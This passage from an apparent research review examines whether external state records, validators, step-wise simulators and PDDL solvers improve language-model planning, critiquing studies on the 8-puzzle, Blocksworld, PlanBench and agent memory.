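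It is unclear what the optimal rate measures, but it may be how close the reported finishing time comes to the best known one. It can't be the share of problems solved optimally, because AutoGen running on Claude had an optimal rate of 92.1% and a success rate of zero. The figures for the full system differ from those in the paper's main comparison, which gives 77.2% instead of 85.5% with Claude and 96.7% instead of 98.1% with GPT-4o.

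No variant removes the log, which holds the external state. Judging by the printed algorithms, removing it would probably have changed little, because the validator and the repair procedure are ordinary code that doesn't read it. The validator takes a schedule and, if available, the list of jobs and machines. The repair procedure takes the schedule and the validator's list of errors.

Geng and Chang also describe these as results for static planning. Nothing changes partway through in static planning, so there are no earlier commitments to remember. The experiment is decent evidence that a coded validator and a repair procedure improve a language model's schedules, but it has almost no bearing on whether persistent state does. To test the log, one would keep the validator and the repair procedure in both conditions, break a machine halfway through the schedule, and check whether the system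 without the log reschedules completed work.

### The 8-puzzle with and without help

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025), a study from Western University, came closer to isolating the effect of external state. It used the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid with one empty square until the numbers are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, and the hardest take 31 moves.

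Four models attempted the same 50 puzzles, ten from each of five levels of difficulty, without code or other tools. Each model had to return a complete list of moves. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% when the prompt gave only the rules, 22% when it also contained examples of step-by-step solutions, and 30% when the examples demonstrated a simple search. GPT-5-mini solved 8% at best, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a single puzzle under one of the three prompts, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved none. The most common failure for Gemini and Llama was an illegal move, which usually means the model had lost track of the board.

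When a model failed, Schepanowski and Ling gave it up to three more attempts. A program worked out the last valid position from the failed attempt, and the model continued from there. They compared three kinds of message:

- "Repeat" gave only the new position, as if it were a fresh puzzle.
- "Specific" also named the mistake, such as an illegal move of tile 6.
- "Suggestive" named the mistake and gave the length of the shortest solution from the new position.

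With the search examples and suggestive feedback, GPT-5-Thinking reached 68%. Its solutions took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens, and used 49 moves on average where 21 would have been enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both peaked at 18%, with the bare "repeat" message. As in Stechly and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4, much of the benefit came without any criticism. With the step-by-step examples, GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini did worse as the feedback became more detailed.

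The "repeat" condition resembles an external record because the program keeps the correct board and returns it to the model. But it also gives the model more attempts, and the study has no condition in which the model simply restarts the original puzzle. The extra attempts alone could explain Gemini's improvement from one of 50 puzzles solved at first to nine (18%) after the retries. If its true success rate were 2%, four independent attempts would solve only about 8% of the puzzles, and restoring the board would account for much of the rest. But one success in 50 is also compatible with a true rate of 5%, at which four attempts would solve about 19% without any record.

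### Legal moves and no solutions

In their last experiment, Schepanowski and Ling had a program do most of the board tracking for the model. At every turn, the program gave the model the current position, the legal moves and the previous move. The model chose one move, the program carried it out, and the next call began with the new position. Each run could last up to 50 moves.

None of the four models solved a puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, Gemini in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini kept going until the limit in 68% of runs. It averaged nearly 47 legal moves per puzzle but ended only about six moves closer to the goal by a standard distance measure.

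That measure, the Manhattan distance, adds up how many squares each tile is from its place. It also helps to explain why knowing the board is not enough. Here is one of the study's puzzles, with a dot for the empty square, and the position after five moves that each reduce the distance as much as possible:

```
Start          After moving 2, 6, 8, 7, 4
4 3 1          . 3 1
7 5 .          4 5 2
8 6 2          7 8 6
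```

The distance has fallen from 11 to 6, but the only two legal moves now, moving the 3 left or putting the 4 back, both raise it to 7. A player who always takes the move that looks best is stuck. One of the models found a 15-move solution to this puzzle. Its first two moves are the same as here and lower the distance to 9, but the distance then rises to 11 again before the puzzle is solved.

Finding that solution requires looking several moves ahead, comparing the results, and going back when a line fails. A correct record of the board tells the planner where every tile is, which rules out illegal moves but doesn't show which legal move leads to the goal. Meyerson and colleagues also passed only the current state from one call to the next, and their system made more than a million correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Unlike the tile planner, it followed a supplied rule that determined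 every move.

Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models have weak planning heuristics, and that further progress may require both explicit state and structured search. The experiment supports this only in part, because it also took away the model's earlier plan and its record of the positions it had visited. Each call began afresh, and the model had to answer with a single number and no explanation. GPT-5-Thinking solved up to 30% of the same puzzles when it could plan the whole sequence at once.

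The models looped partly because the record contained only the present position and the last move. Avoiding loops requires a list of all the earlier positions. A program could easily keep that list and remove any move that leads back to one of them. With those moves removed, the models would probably have looped far less, though GPT-5-mini's wandering suggests that they might still not have reached the goal.

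### Acting one step at a time in a simulator

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a much better record, using a program that simulates a PDDL task and returns the new state after every action. The model can also ask for the current state, the possible actions or its past actions, and it can go back to the start.

They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, under two conditions on 102 Blocksworld tasks from the International Planning Competition. In the direct condition, the model wrote a complete plan, and a program checked it. If the plan was invalid, the model started over with no information about the error. In the step-by-step condition, the model used the simulator. Both conditions allowed 180 seconds per task and included an outside check of the final plan, so the comparison comes close to $D - C$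 in the table at the start of this section.

| System | Solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planner | 87 (85.3%) | None |

The model solved three more tasks with the simulator than in the direct condition. Göbel and colleagues ran each task only once, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The simulator condition also used about 14.4 million more tokens. The budgets were equal in time but not in tokens, and with equal tokens the model could have made several times as many attempts in the direct condition.

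The model using the simulator classified six tasks as unsolvable and stopped early. At least four of them were solvable, since the same model found valid plans for them in the direct condition. Among tasks in the 80s of the task order, most of which are hard, working step by step was clearly worse, with 20% solved against 50% in the direct condition. But this range contains only about ten tasks, and the simulator did slightly better on the very hardest tasks.

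Göbel and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave the wrong kind of feedback. It confirms that an action was possible and reports the new state, but doesn't indicate whether the model is any closer to the goal. A programming agent, by contrast, gets error messages and failed tests that point to a specific fault. This explanation fits the 8-puzzle results but remains a hypothesis, which they propose testing by adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the feedback. The simulator could probably also add little because tracking the state is fairly easy in Blocksworld, where most actions set new facts outright.

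The four older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues studied had to query the state themselves, and they did worse with a simulator than without one. In 58% of runs with at least one action, the agent never queried the state. Agents averaged 5.8 actions and half a query per run, although their instructions advised them to check the state when unsure. About two thirds of the attempts ended when the agent tried an impossible action.

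The call limit was high enough for the agents to check the state before every step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues blame overconfidence, saying the agents committed to actions one at a time, before they had a complete plan, based on beliefs they rarely checked.

The simulators differ in two ways that probably matter. Göbel and colleagues' program sends the new state after every action and lets the model start over, while the other study's simulator only acknowledged each action, and mistakes were final. The studies also tested different models, so we can't tell from the results how much each difference contributed. Still, it seems sensible to show the model the record at each step rather than only on request.

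The same study includes a rare case in which researchers added only a memory and kept everything else the same. Whenever an agent made a malformed call, such as one with the wrong number of arguments, a second call to the model wrote a short lesson, which stayed in view for the rest of the run. The success rates were:

| Model | Without the memory | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 35.0% |
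| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.5% | 7.5% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The memory held lessons about how to write a call, but most failures came from impossible actions, which those lessons didn't address. The results are therefore poor evidence about whether a record of the state would help, though they do suggest that storing more information doesn't help by itself.

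### Handing the search to a solver

A solver supplies the search that the 8-puzzle models lacked. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Oxford that turns a request into PDDL and passes it to a conventional planner. A coordinating model first writes a structured summary of the request, then the PDDL files. It reads the error messages from the planner and a validator, and picks a specialised agent to fix the problem, such as one that repairs syntax or checks timing. After up to four rounds of revision, another agent translates the plan into ordinary language.

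The table compares each model alone with the same model inside the system. The scores are averages over four sets of PlanBench tasks and over the three parts of Google's Natural Plan benchmark, which covers calendars, meetings and trips.

| Model | PlanBench, alone | PlanBench, with solver | Natural Plan, alone | Natural Plan, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% | 57.8% | 56.6% |
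| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% | 38.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% | 91.9% | 91.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash also gained 15 points on PlanBench, from 74.7% to 89.7%. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing on either benchmark, because it already solved nearly all the tasks alone. Two of the four PlanBench sets use disguised names, and GPT-4 failed almost all such tasks in 2023.

GPT-5.4's gain of 70 points is the most striking result, but its starting score looks suspicious because it is far below that of GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model. La Malfa and colleagues don't explain the difference. GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no reasoning, a setting that had a large effect in Lu and colleagues' simulated kitchen. If so, the solver replaced reasoning that the model could have done itself, and a fair comparison would give the model without the solver as many extra tokens as the system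 used for its revisions.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference answer, so it could mark a valid plan wrong for differing from the reference. When the researchers had it judge the same GPT-5.4 results three times, its scores for a single set of tasks varied by up to 12 points. This variation is too small to explain a gain of 70 points, but it is larger than most of the differences on Natural Plan.

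The reference answers can also be a problem. On the trip-planning tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 98.4%. The benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 counted it only in the departure city. A solver can't correct this kind of misunderstanding, and GPT-5.4 scored even lower with the solver, at 3.3%.

On tasks that are easy to plan but awkward to translate, the system sometimes did harm. La Malfa and colleagues tried the longest corridors from *SokoBench*, those of 90 to 100 squares:

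| Model | Alone | With solver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | About 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 68% |

Both Gemini models could usually solve these corridors unaided. Using a formal description added a step where they could get the length wrong, as happened in the original study.

The quality of the translation can determine whether a solver helps. Laule and colleagues compared several systems using the same fairly strong model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their own PDDLCoder, which uses a solver and lets the model test and edit its files, solved 89.6% of the tasks, compared with 74.5% for the model alone with step-by-step prompting. Two earlier systems that also used a solver, NL2Plan and VML_PDDL, solved only 45.3% and 34.9%. The ranking didn't always hold for other models.

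### Records that agents ignore or that go out of date

A record can fail to help an agent even when it contains the right fact. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of agents with several kinds of long-term memory, examined 55 episodes in which the memory system had found the correct, most recent value and placed it in the agent's input. The agent acted on that value in only 30 of them. Better retrieval barely changed this. Even when the memory was a complete and accurate transcript, agents ignored up to half of the facts they needed in tasks that required several at once.

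Replacing some of the stored facts with outdated ones also clearly hurt one design that combined several kinds of memory. This was the only effect of its kind to survive correction for multiple comparisons. The way a system wrote its entries seemed to matter too. A memory that used fixed text patterns to pick out facts was hardly affected, because the patterns rejected many of the corrupted records. When a language model picked out the facts instead, it accepted those records and the harm was greater, though that result didn't survive the correction.

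A language model that updates a planning record can pick out a new landing time from an airline's chatty email, even when a fixed pattern might miss it. But it can also turn last week's email into an entry that looks just as current.

An expired entry is hard to notice when no message directly states that it has expired. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which new information makes an older memory invalid. The scenarios test whether a model detects that the old belief is outdated, rejects a question that assumes it, and acts on the new state without a reminder. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question and had trouble recognising when a change in one fact should cancel related memories.

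In the family dinner, for example, James's delay also cancels the plan for him to drive Emily home. Chao and colleagues propose a memory that searches for affected entries when new information arrives. SagaLLM's dependency graph could also do this.

An agent may not have time to check every old entry in its memory. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave agents a memory of six entries and limited how many they could verify. One entry was a constraint that a later record had withdrawn. The entry linked to its source, so the agent could have discovered the change, but models often relied on the old constraint without following the link. Rules for choosing which entries to verify restored accurate decisions. A sensible rule for a planner might be to verify whichever constraint rules out the most attractive option.

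Repeatedly rewriting a record can also degrade it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly condensed its notes. The notes helped at first, but after enough rounds the agent did worse than it would have with no memory. The survey also cites a benchmark in which keeping the recent history in the context beat several purpose-built memory systems. Appending events to a log, as ALAS does, avoids repeated rewriting until the log no longer fits in the context and a model has to summarise it.

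### Gains by kind of help and strength of model

The next table lists these results beside some of the clearest from earlier sections. The last column gives the share of the original failures that the help removed, which makes models with different starting points easier to compare. A model that already solves 97% of its tasks, for example, can gain at most three percentage points.

| Help added | Model and task | Without | With | Failures removed |
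|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of lasting rules after compaction | Choosing between two actions | 54% | 93–96% | 85–91% |
| List of constraints in ATLAS | Gemini 2.5 Pro, travel | 30.0% | 44.4% | 21% |
| True state after every action | Claude Haiku 4.5, Blocksworld | 63.7% | 66.7% | 8% |
| True state on request | GPT-4o, five domains | 57.5% | 40.0% | None |
| Sound checker with error reports | GPT-4, Blocksworld | 40% | 87% | 78% |
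| Solver | GPT-5.4, PlanBench | 27.8% | 97.5% | 97% |
| Solver | GPT-5-mini, PlanBench | 76.6% | 91.6% | 64% |
| Solver | Gemini 3 Flash, PlanBench | 97.6% | 97.8% | 6% |

The tasks differ too much for an exact ranking, but lists of rules and constraints helped, while records of the current state in the simulators added little or nothing. The program restored rules that were no longer in the model's context and that the model could not have recovered by reasoning more. The state records mostly repeated what the model could work out from the task and its own actions.

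This suggests that a record is most useful when it holds information the model can't derive, such as most of Geng and Chang's commitments. But the model can derive the causal dependencies in a fully described puzzle, and many of the tests researchers use to argue for external state are puzzles of this type.

Checkers and solvers produced the largest gains in planning itself, but their size depended heavily on how well the model did alone. A model's release date is a poor predictor of the gain. GPT-5.4 gained more from a solver than the older GPT-5-mini did. In Sharma and Sharma's scheduling problems, a solver greatly helped Claude Opus 4.6 but slightly lowered GPT-5.5's score, although both models date from 2026. A developer would have to measure a model's unaided score on the task before deciding what to add.

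The solver's effect on Gemini 3 Flash's PlanBench results is too small to distinguish from errors by the judge. A harder benchmark might still reveal an effect. Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, for example, involve hundreds of objects, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about a third of them. Far fewer results exist for records than for solvers on models of this strength. These tests do not yet show whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would keep track of a long list of commitments just as well without a record.
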